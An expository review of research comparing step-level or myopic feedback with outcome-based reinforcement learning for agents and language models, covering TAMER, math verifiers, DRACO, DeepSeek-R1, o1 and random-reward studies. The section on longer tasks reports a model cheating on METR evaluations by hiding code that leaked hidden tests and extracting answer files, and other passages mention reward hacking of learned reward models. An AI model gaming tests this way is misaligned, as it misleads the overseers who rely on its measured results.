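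Knox and Stone suspect that the learning program caused the gap. TAMER described the board with 22 numbers, such as the height of each column, and adjusted each number's weight slightly after every rating. Some of the far better programs used the same kind of description but adjusted their weights in large batches after many games. A follow-up paper, *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), reports that an outcome-based program trained with similarly gradual adjustments cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Among similar learners, then, training on ratings was faster and produced better play. The huge gap in the table mostly reflects differences in learning methods, so it is weak evidence about how good the trainers' judgment was.

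The follow-up also has a cleaner comparison, in which the agents trained by people and the agents trained on outcomes used the same kind of model. The task was Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one of them. Nineteen people trained agents. Knox and Stone tuned one outcome-trained agent to do well over three attempts and another to do well over twenty. On average, the agents that people trained beat the one tuned for twenty attempts during the first five attempts, and the two were about equal after that. Over all twenty attempts, the agents that people trained earned more reward than either outcome-trained agent.

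Results differed between trainers, however. Agents from the five best trainers stayed ahead throughout, while agents from the five worst fell somewhat behind the agent tuned for twenty attempts. The car acts about every 0.15 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to rate a single action. The program therefore divided each key press among the actions of the previous 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, so a step in this task was a short burst of actions.

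Both experiments change the source of the feedback and how far the credit travels, so they cannot isolate the effect of either. They do show a fast start followed by an early plateau, a pattern that recurs in later TAMER work. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that a TAMER agent playing *Infinite Mario*, a version of the Nintendo game, learned a good strategy much faster than other methods did, though not an optimal one.

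The plateau need not be at the trainer's own level. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people trained neural-network agents to play the Atari game *Bowling*. Each person first played two games, then practiced giving feedback for ten minutes. After fifteen minutes of training, every agent scored at least as well as its trainer had. That supports Lindner's view that people can recognize better play than they can produce. But two games are a weak measure of a person's skill, and the controls may have limited some players more than their judgment did.

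### The same ratings over different horizons

The Atari cases that Marklund and colleagues cited had no myopic agent for comparison. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had already used real trainers to compare myopic and non-myopic agents, varying the discount γ from 0 (fully myopic) to 1.

In one test, researchers trained new agents on models of the ratings that 19 people had given in Mountain Car, changing only the discount, which sets how far ahead an agent looks. But the original trainers had worked with myopic agents and might have rated differently if the agents had behaved differently. So in a second test, people trained agents that were already using the discount being tested. The task was a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. The agent recalculated its best behavior almost immediately after each new rating,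 so slow learning could not explain the differences between discounts.

In both tasks, performance was best with low discount factors and collapsed as the discount factor approached 1. Knox and Stone attribute this to loops that earn a positive total reward, which they call positive circuits. People tend to give more praise than criticism, and 86.6 percent of the trainers in the grid task created at least one such loop.

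Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 1 for every move toward the goal and −0.5 for every move away from it. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight to the goal earns a total discounted reward of about 17.4 before the attempt ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns about 25.4, so a long-horizon agent never reaches the goal. A myopic agent considers only the immediate reward, so it keeps moving toward the goal.

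The problem disappears in this example if reaching the goal sends the agent back to the start and the ratings keep accumulating. Repeating the route is then worth 100, far more than the loop. When Knox and Stone changed the grid task this way, the agent generally performed well at every discount factor below 1. They call the agent with γ = 0.99 the first to learn successfully over a long horizon from a person's rewards.

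That agent also had an advantage over the myopic ones. Two further tests gave some evidence that long-horizon agents learn where the goal is, while myopic agents learn the moves that lead there. An agent that knows where the goal is can find another way if someone blocks the usual route, and it might find a shorter route than its trainer knew. A myopic agent needs its trainer to approve the new route move by move. The short horizon therefore makes the agent less capable, even though the ratings are the same.

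It is unclear how much of this benefit would carry over to larger tasks. The grid is small enough for the agent to recalculate the value of every square about forty times per move. When Knox and Stone made the agent concentrate its calculations on nearby squares, as agents in large environments must, the long-horizon agents did worse, apparently again because of the excess praise.

### Grade-school mathematics

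The best-known comparison with language models is *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter model and the word problems in GSM8K. Most of the training began with a model that had learned to imitate human-written solutions.

The team then trained two verifiers. For the outcome verifier, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and every line of a solution counted as right if the final answer was right. For the step verifier, people found the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The lines before it counted as right, and the rest counted as wrong. A major mistake was a false statement or a step that had to be undone before the solution could succeed.

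To train the model with the outcome verifier, the team had it write 96 complete solutions to a problem, kept the one with the highest score, and taught the model to imitate it. With the step verifier, the team treated each line as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 versions of the next line and continued from the one the verifier scored highest. The table gives the percentage of 1,319 test problems that each model got wrong.

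| Further training | One solution | Majority vote among 96 | Verifier's choice among 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.1 | 22.3 | 14.1 |
| Imitating solutions with the right final answer | 35.0 | 20.2 | 14.2 |
| Outcome verifier | 31.2 | 17.8 | 12.7 |
| Step verifier | 34.4 | 17.6 | 12.9 |

When a verifier chose the answer from 96 attempts, the two kinds of training were 0.2 points apart, or about three problems. When the model had only one attempt, the one trained with the outcome verifier did better by 3.2 points, or about 42 problems. This difference would matter little to a developer who can run 96 attempts per question, but it would matter more to most chatbot users, who get one.

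The near tie is weak evidence about immediate feedback. The people who labeled the steps saw the complete solution and a reference solution, so they didn't have to predict how the solution would turn out. Also, because 1,560 solutions were too few to train a verifier from scratch, the team started the step verifier from the outcome verifier, which had already been trained on final answers. The experiment changed both what the feedback measured and how far back through the steps credit had to be assigned, but the step ratings still contained a good deal of information about outcomes.

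The two verifiers were also more alike than their training labels suggest. The outcome verifier's scores matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had learned from only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a correct step more easily than it can compute the final answer internally. This would also explain why training with the outcome verifier beat training directly on the final answers, even though the verifier predicted those answers imperfectly.

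Training on final answers alone did more harm to the reasoning. A model that started with only five worked examples and was trained this way gave nearly as many right answers as a model trained to imitate hundreds of words of human reasoning per problem. But 19.8 percent of its right answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4 percent for the model trained by imitation. One solution contained the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total. Using the outcome verifier for training as well as for choosing answers reduced the share of right answers with a wrong step to 5.5 percent.

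Uesato and colleagues warn that outcome training probably looks better in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. The ProcessBench labels showed that this holds less well for harder problems. The choice of verifier also mattered more on competition problems. When Lightman and colleagues had each verifier choose among 1,860 solutions per MATH problem, the one trained on human step labels picked a right answer for 78 percent of problems, and the one trained on outcomes did so for 72 percent. The two verifiers had learned from different sets of solutions. The team also did not use either verifier to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result does not show how well a model learns from step ratings.

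### Replies judged by what follows

In conversation, a rater who sees only the reply can miss the value of a clarifying question. If someone asks a chatbot who won the football championship, the chatbot can guess which sport and year she means, or it can ask. Raters may prefer the guess because it looks complete, while the question looks unhelpful.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, rated a chatbot's reply after letting the conversation continue. They used questions that people had answered differently, and simulated one user for each answer. When the chatbot asked a clarifying question, each simulated user replied in line with their answer, and the chatbot then answered the original question. The clarifying question's score was the share of simulated users who received the answer they expected.

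For each problem, one model proposed six clarifying questions. The same six were ranked in two ways, using either simulated conversations or an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies. Training then adjusted only the clarifying question, and a separate model wrote the final answers. Credit was assigned over one step in both cases, so this experiment tests the effect of what the rater sees.

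The table shows how closely the chatbot's answers matched the expected ones on 1,960 test questions. The measure is an F1 score out of 100, which penalizes both missing and wrong answers.

| Base model | Before preference training | Rated on the question alone | Rated after the simulated answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

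Rating after the simulated answer improved results by 4.4 to 5.6 points more than rating the question alone, which hardly helped two of the three models. Part of this gain may come from the change of rater. The simulation checked answers against a key, while the reward model was a general model for scoring chatbot replies, not designed to rank clarifying questions. A person who knew all the intended meanings could probably have picked a good question without seeing any answers, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a rater. They also scored each question by how likely the model was to produce the expected answers after the users replied. This used the same later turn, but on Llama 2 it did slightly worse than rating the question alone.

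These chatbots always asked a question first, which adds a turn for the user. When the chatbot could choose between asking and answering, training on later turns raised its score by 0.9 to 4.3 points, depending on the model. Overall scores were much lower in this setting. Ties counted in favor of a direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

As in the shopping experiment, the chatbot's score depended on something it could not change, which here was the answer the user expected. Simulations of open-ended conversations lack this safeguard unless the developer fixes the user's goal in advance.

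*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to whole conversations with such a goal. A simulator plays out ways in which the conversation could continue after a reply, and a scoring function rates each complete conversation by how well it served the goal:

Reward for a reply = average score of the whole conversation, over simulated continuations after that reply

Like the soft labels for lines of mathematics, this average estimates the value of the situation after the reply, so a developer can train each reply separately and still reward a question that helps three turns later. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the simulated user matches real users. If real users would lose patience after the second question and the simulated one never does, the chatbot will learn to ask too many questions. Farquhar's team would also put this method near the riskier end of its range, because the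 agent takes part in the simulated future that determines its reward.

### Agents without a test suite

Most agent training rewards success on an automatic check. In *DRACO*, Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked how well an agent could learn without such a check. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a simulation of nine apps in which an agent writes code to do errands that can take dozens of steps. Each task has hidden unit tests, which the researchers used to measure success but not to train the main system.

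The training compares six attempts at the same task. A judge, GPT-5.4, writes criteria for the task, extends them after reading each attempt, and drops any criterion that all six attempts met. It then marks each attempt on the remaining criteria. With p criteria passed and f failed, the attempt's reward is

R = (p − f) / (p + f)

Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This is ordinary training on a score for the whole trajectory, except that a judge replaces the unit tests. DRACO also assigns credit to individual steps. For every criterion, the judge names the steps responsible for the pass or failure, and a step's quality is the share of the criteria attributed to it that passed. Training then concentrates the reward for a successful attempt on its high-quality steps and the penalty for an unsuccessful attempt on its low-quality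 steps.

Suppose an attempt has three steps of equal length with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0. If the attempt earned an advantage of +1 over the group, ordinary training pushes all three steps up by 1, while DRACO pushes them up by 2, 1 and 0. If the advantage was −1, DRACO gives the steps 0, −1 and −2. In both cases the total is the same as in ordinary training. A good step in a bad attempt can avoid a penalty but is never rewarded, so the outcome of the whole attempt still determines whether a step can be rewarded or penalized.

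The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 90 tasks. The table shows how often it succeeded on 168 new tasks, on 417 harder ones with unfamiliar apps, and on customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which were not part of the training. Each figure is an average over the last three saved versions of the model.

| Training | New tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) | Customer service (%) |
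| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Judge with a fixed list of criteria | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| The same, with step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Judge with criteria for each task | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| The same, with step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Even a judge with a fixed list of criteria matched the unit tests, probably because unit tests are accurate but measure only success or failure. If all six attempts succeed or all six fail, those attempts provide no training signal. This must have happened often, since the untrained model already solved nearly half of the new tasks in all three tries. The judge can still score a clean success above a lucky one. Its advantage was larger for reliability. DRACO's agent solved 72.8 percent of the new tasks in all three tries, compared with 63.3 percent for the agent trained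 on unit tests.

Step credit improved results on the new tasks by 3.2 points when the judge wrote criteria for each task and by 0.8 points when it used a fixed list. On the harder tasks, using step credit with the fixed list made the agent slightly worse. A criterion such as "handles errors properly" could apply to almost any step, whereas "reads every page of the song list before counting" applies to only a few, so the judge is more likely to identify the step at fault.

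These differences are somewhat uncertain. The 5.3-point lead over unit tests is about nine tasks, and the 1.6-point lead on the harder set is about seven. Gandhi and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training, so their results don't show how much performance would vary between training runs. Training on random rewards also raised success on the new tasks, from 69.4 to 74.0 percent, so more than a quarter of DRACO's gain might not come from the quality of its ratings.

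On an older model, Qwen2.5-32B, a method based on outcomes did better than DRACO. DRACO raised success on the new tasks from 35.7 to 62.9 percent, but SALT, which distributes credit from the unit tests over the steps, reached 66.2 percent. On the harder tasks, SALT reached 36.8 percent and DRACO 34.0 percent. The SALT figures come from its own developers, who may have trained for longer or on different settings. Still, the unit-test agent in the table had no step credit, and SALT's results suggest that outcome rewards work better with it.

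DRACO's judge read the complete attempt before rating any step, so its ratings could reflect what each step had led to, even though it had no access to the unit tests. DRACO is therefore not myopic training, and its success does not show that a rater can rate steps well without seeing their results. The judge was also an AI model stronger than the agent, rather than a human.

Gandhi's team tested whether the judge has to be stronger than the agent. They had the agent's own model do the judging, and it passed a criterion only if three separate readings agreed. Success on the new tasks was 81.1 percent, about the same as with unit tests, and success on customer service was the highest of all, at 21.1 percent. The cost of judging fell from $1,607 to $316. This counts against Ngo's claim that a rater must be more intelligent than the agent, at least for raters who have seen how the attempt went.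 The weaker judge's errors were mostly lenient. In a check with single readings, it passed 30.4 percent of the criteria that GPT-5.4 had failed, and failed only 1.3 percent of those GPT-5.4 had passed. An agent that trained for longer might learn to exploit this leniency.

It is still unknown whether the judges blamed the right steps. Gandhi and colleagues point out that crediting the wrong steps can still improve a model, and Shen and colleagues found that strong models were poor at locating the step where a programming run went wrong. It may be easier to identify which step met a specific criterion than which step made the whole attempt fail.

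### A stronger model that grades every token

On-policy distillation makes the steps as small as possible. A student model writes a text, and a stronger teacher model grades every token as it would have appeared to the teacher at that point. In the simplest version, the score is

Score of a token = log(teacher's probability for it) − log(student's probability for it)

If the teacher would have written a token with probability 0.6 and the student with 0.3, the score is about +0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher's probability is 0.01 and the student's is 0.2, the score is about −3, and training makes the token less likely. Each token's score doesn't depend on what the student wrote next, and a developer can adjust each token's probability using that score alone. In form, this is as immediate as feedback can be, because there is no need to work out which tokens led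 to a later result.

When the teacher is a reasoning model that learned from checked answers, its foresight comes from that training, and its probabilities already favor the tokens that tended to lead to right answers. Credit assignment took place over a very large number of the teacher's own attempts, and the student receives the result. Sun and colleagues got their forecasts for simulated robots in much the same way, from an agent already trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. A student's success under such a teacher shows that immediate ratings can pass on what the teacher learned from outcomes, which is useful for making small models cheaply, but not that immediate ratings could have taught it in the first place.

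The formula also limits the student more strictly than approval does. The student's average score over its own choices is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. A human rater might approve of a good step that she would never have taken herself, as the *Bowling* trainers presumably did, but this formula gives a lower score to a token the teacher would seldom write, even if it leads to a better continuation.

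A fairer test of whether foresight can replace outcomes would use a teacher that had never learned from outcomes, such as a model trained only on human text and on people's comparisons of single replies. If its student matched an outcome-trained model of the same size, that would strongly support Farquhar and colleagues' position. But the student would more likely stop improving near its teacher's level, because the score doesn't reward further improvement.

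## What outcome rewards added to preference-trained assistants

Developers used to finish training chat models mainly with preference tuning. Since 2024 they have also trained similar models on outcomes and published scores for both kinds. Comparing those scores is a rougher test than training a student on a teacher that had never learned from outcomes, which nobody seems to have done.

Both kinds of model start as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. To make a preference-trained assistant, a developer first trains the base model to imitate examples of good replies, then tunes it on comparisons between replies. These comparisons don't have to come from people. The Chinese company DeepSeek collected 66,000 of them by having one of its own models judge each pair four times in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner.

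To train an agent on outcomes, a developer needs tasks whose results a program can check. DeepSeek used 26,000 math questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. A math answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't, and code earns a reward if it passes tests. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

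### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is the pair of models that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe. For the first model, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a base model with 671 billion parameters, skipped the imitation stage and trained it only on checked answers. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required format. The training then computed

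Adjustment for an attempt = (its reward − average reward of the sixteen) / standard deviation of the sixteen rewards

If all sixteen attempts follow the format and four are right, the right ones get an adjustment of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same adjustment, so training doesn't distinguish the lines that helped from those that didn't. If all sixteen are wrong, the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will get a right answer in less than 2 percent of groups of sixteen, which may be why DeepSeek's early runs with smaller models failed to improve much.

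*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper by the same team, reports that R1-Zero's training run used 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Rating them line by line would have meant reading about 70 times as many solutions as OpenAI's raters labeled, and most were much longer. The computing for the run cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices, not counting the base model.

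The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers also grew much longer because it learned to check its work and try other approaches.

The base model's starting score of 15.6 percent makes the gain look bigger than it was, because a base model hasn't been trained to answer questions in a set format. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because DeepSeek trained it from the same base model, using example replies and reinforcement learning that included preference rewards. DeepSeek trained the finished R1 with outcome rewards as well as example replies and preference rewards.

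| Test | V3 | R1-Zero (outcomes only) | R1 (outcomes, examples and preferences) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions, GPQA (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces programming contests (rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| Fixing real software problems, SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| Following exact instructions, IF-Eval (%) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |
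| Replies to hard user requests, Arena-Hard (score) | 85.5 | 53.6 | 92.3 |

R1-Zero beat V3 by almost 39 points on the AIME but was much worse at following instructions and writing the kind of replies users like. The two scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek attributes its small gains in software engineering to slow tests, which limited how much outcome training it could do on such tasks.

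V3 and R1-Zero are an imperfect comparison. DeepSeek describes V3's reinforcement learning only briefly, and that training may have included some checked answers. V3 also had to handle a wide range of tasks, and it didn't learn to reason at length before answering.

The gain may also have little to do with the optimization horizon. *MONA* defines a step as ending when the system gets a reward or a response from its environment. R1-Zero wrote its reasoning and its answer without any response in between, so each attempt was a single step. A MONA rater with the answer key would have given the same rewards. R1-Zero's scores therefore show how much better it is to train on checked answers than on opinions about replies, but they are little evidence of what an agent loses when a reward can't affect the training of earlier steps.

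### Step ratings that DeepSeek dropped

DeepSeek tried training with a process reward model, which scores smaller steps such as single lines of reasoning, but gave it up. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scores. DeepSeek thought process reward models were good at choosing among finished answers, but did not help enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

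The DeepSeek team published no scores from these attempts, and it cautions that the approach could still work despite its failures. It also avoided learned reward models that score only the final answer, because it feared reward hacking there too. DeepSeek may therefore have cared more about whether a program could check the reward or a model had to estimate it than about whether to reward outcomes or steps.

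DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo, in which one model divides an answer into parts and a second model estimates how promising each partial answer is. The answers had too many possible continuations to search well, and the team could not train the second model to estimate accurately enough for the process to keep improving.

A small experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* gives firmer evidence about reward predictions. PPO, an older training algorithm, trains a second model to predict the final reward from the text so far. A setting called λ controls how much a token's credit depends on these predictions. With λ at 1, the credit is the actual final reward minus the prediction at that token. With λ at 0.95, the usual default, the credit comes mostly from how the prediction changes over the next few dozen tokens. When DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on competition math,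 PPO with λ at 0.95 did considerably worse than DeepSeek's own method, but PPO with λ at 1 did almost as well.

Relying less on forecasts therefore helped, even though the forecasts came from a model trained on outcomes. DeepSeek thinks such forecasts are even harder to make when a model reasons at length, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early on. A human rater would face the same difficulty. If she marks a line down because it is wrong, she may discourage the model from trying an idea, noticing that it fails and changing course, which is how R1-Zero got many of its right answers.

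When DeepSeek trained for too long on preference rewards from its helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. The team therefore used these rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI had announced a similar gain four months before DeepSeek. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. On single attempts at the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o scored 9.3 percent and o1 scored 74.4 percent. On simulated Codeforces contests, GPT-4o outperformed 11 percent of human competitors and o1 outperformed 89 percent.

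The gains varied by subject. On graduate-level questions, scores rose from 59.5 to 92.8 percent in physics and from 40.2 to 64.7 percent in chemistry, but only from 61.6 to 69.2 percent in biology. Perhaps biology questions depend more on remembering facts, which longer reasoning can't supply.

OpenAI tested o1 at its maximum thinking time and found that it improved with more training and with more time to think. Some of its lead over GPT-4o therefore comes from computing during the test. But extra computing did little for GPT-4o, since taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score only to 13.4 percent. To use extra time well, a model has to detect its mistakes and build on what it has already tried, and o1 apparently learned to do this in training.

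OpenAI's comparison is harder to interpret than DeepSeek's because OpenAI didn't describe the rewards it used for o1 or say whether o1 started from the same base model as GPT-4o. Its results mainly suggest that gains like DeepSeek's aren't limited to one laboratory.

### Longer tasks and cheating

Tasks that take an agent many steps should provide better evidence about the effect of the training horizon, because the agent sees the response to each command before choosing the next one. METR measures a model's performance on such tasks by its time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, the time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a preference-trained assistant from 2023, and 121 minutes for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

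That is a 35-fold increase, but outcome training was only one of the differences. OpenAI had also changed the scale of its models and their training data, the tools had improved, and o3 could reason at much greater length. A preference-trained model with the same advantages would presumably also have beaten GPT-4 by a wide margin. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

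The measurements have become less reliable as agents have learned to cheat. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

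| How METR counts attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for finding the answer in a file. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the highest figure is almost certainly much too high.

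Hiding code in intermediate submissions is the kind of plan that myopic training is meant to discourage. METR didn't examine how the model came to behave this way, and it notes that the wording of the prompts may affect how often models cheat. But if outcome training does encourage such plans, some of its measured advantage on long tasks doesn't reflect better work. Software that passes its tests but that maintainers would not accept also adds to the measured advantage without being better work.

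### Gains from random rewards

In mathematics, researchers can test more directly how much the outcomes contributed by replacing the check on each answer with a coin toss and keeping the rest of the training the same. Shao and others did roughly this in a 2025 paper known as *Spurious Rewards*. Their best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small math model from Alibaba, tested on a set of 500 competition problems called MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the later debate, reports that training on true rewards raised the model's accuracy by 29.1 points, compared with 21.4 for random rewards.

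If this result is taken at face value, almost three quarters of the gain did not depend on whether the answers were right. But random rewards only slightly improved other model families, such as Llama and OLMo 2, or made them worse. Even for the Qwen model, most of the gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

One explanation for Qwen2.5-Math's gain from random rewards involves a cap that training algorithms commonly place on how far an update can move a token's probability, for example 20 percent in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by only 11 percent before it reaches 1, so the cap limits its decreases but never its increases. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so on balance the likely tokens become even more likely. This would strengthen the model's existing habits, including its useful habit of reasoning in the style of program code. Critics calculate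 that the effect is too small to explain the gain.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. Only correct rewards produced stable gains on a new benchmark. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the Qwen base model was probably better than its score suggested, because the test prompts didn't match what it was used to. Random rewards gave only marginal gains to a version that Alibaba had already tuned to follow instructions. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the expected form.

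*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gain to changes inside the model that bring out memorized answers. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward. This assumes part of what the paper sets out to show, because a model can also start getting a question right by reasoning better.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains its results with random rewards, because none of the datasets it trained on appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But the model could still have seen the test problems. A third explanation in the review is that random rewards help any model that is already strong, since some gains also appear outside the Qwen family.

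*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea that the starting model matters. It trained versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a math problem. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from abilities the model already had and the prompt brought out.

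*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, caps and models. It reports agreement that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. DeepSeek's results hold up fairly well against this concern. The 2025 AIME took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, and R1 solved 11.3 of its 15 problems on average while V3 solved 3.3. That gap of 53 percentage points is larger than the 41-point gap on the 2024 exam, so memorized answers can't account for much of it.

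DeepSeek also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model released in August 2024, before any reasoning model was available whose answers could have leaked into its training data. Outcome training brought it to 18.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, compared with 4.6 percent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Showing directly how much R1-Zero's gain depended on the answer key would still require a run with random rewards on a model as large as R1-Zero.

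### Whether the base model could already do it

Even a gain that depends on correct rewards may not involve any new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that the base model would sometimes write the same solutions as outcome-trained models. It reports that training makes good solutions more frequent but often narrows the range of problems the model can solve at all. Six popular training algorithms performed about equally well, and none came close to using the base model's full potential.

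Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts. In 256 attempts it has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once, so in this sense the problem was already within its reach. If outcome training raises the success rate to 60 percent, the model hasn't gained any ability by this standard, but it is far more useful. A user of the base model would have had to find one of the two or three right answers among 256.

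Ngo expects training on outcomes to be necessary because agents must find strategies that no rater would have recognized. If outcome training mostly makes good but rare solutions common, a rater only has to recognize such a solution when the model writes it, and immediate feedback could in principle produce the same gain. In practice, checking a solution against an answer key takes almost no effort, while experts without a reference solution hesitated over problems with known answers. On this view, mathematics shows the value of easy, reliable checking, and AlphaGo remains the better evidence that outcome training can lead to new strategies.

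DeepSeek's interpretation is partly compatible with this. Its team concludes that base models already have considerable potential for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power can bring it out. The team also acknowledges that the base model's training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models.

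The DeepSeek team believes that R1-Zero found strategies that human-written solutions leave out, such as explicit reflection and checking. Results from a 2024 Chinese math olympiad give this some support. R1-Zero, which was not trained to imitate worked solutions after pretraining, scored 88.1 percent, while the finished R1 scored 78.8. R1 did better on most other tests.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* also finds that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning. DeepSeek's results are consistent with this. A 32-billion-parameter model that imitated R1 scored 72.6 percent on the 2024 AIME, while a similar model trained directly on outcomes scored 47.0 percent, although R1 had itself learned from outcomes.

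*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position on the base model's limit. A curriculum usually makes the problems harder as the model improves, so that at each stage the model gets some answers right that training can reinforce. If that works, a limit measured on a fixed set of problems would reflect the training method rather than outcome rewards in general.

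### Work without an answer key

Published results show a large gain from outcome training on tasks where a program can check the result. Evidence for other tasks is limited, and some of the best comes from DeepSeek's intermediate versions of R1. DeepSeek first rewrote some of R1-Zero's output into a few thousand worked solutions and trained the base model to imitate them. It then trained the model on outcomes, with a small extra reward for keeping to one language. After another round of imitation, it finished with a stage that combined outcome and preference rewards.

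| Test | Before the outcome stage | After it | Before the mixed stage | After it (R1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (%) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (%) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena-Hard (score) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% of comparisons won) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The outcome stage raised the mathematics score by 15 points and barely changed instruction following. It had small, opposite effects on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, the two tests of general replies. Most of the improvement on those two tests came in the stage that added preference rewards. That stage also included more outcome training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the preference rewards, but the earlier outcome stage had produced no similar improvement.

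The tests of general replies use a language model to compare single replies, so they measure roughly what preference tuning optimizes. A reply that sounds good but misleads the user would score well. These tests can't show whether outcome training would have produced advice that served people better in the end.

Similarly, OpenAI's human trainers preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks that mainly involve language. For tasks that can't be reliably checked, such as writing, DeepSeek relies on human-made examples and only a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning.

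The gains extended somewhat to subjects outside the training data. R1 also beat V3 on exam questions in the social sciences and humanities. This surprised DeepSeek's team, who suggest that longer reasoning helps a model understand the question. But these were multiple-choice questions, which also have answer keys, even though the model had not trained on them.

A clean test would train two copies of one large base model, one on step ratings alone and the other on outcomes alone, with the same tasks, tools and compute. No developer seems to have published such a test. The nearest comparisons, by Uesato and colleagues and by Gandhi and colleagues, used much smaller models, and in both the raters had seen each attempt to its end. The closest attempt at full scale is DeepSeek's process reward model, which the team abandoned and released no scores for.
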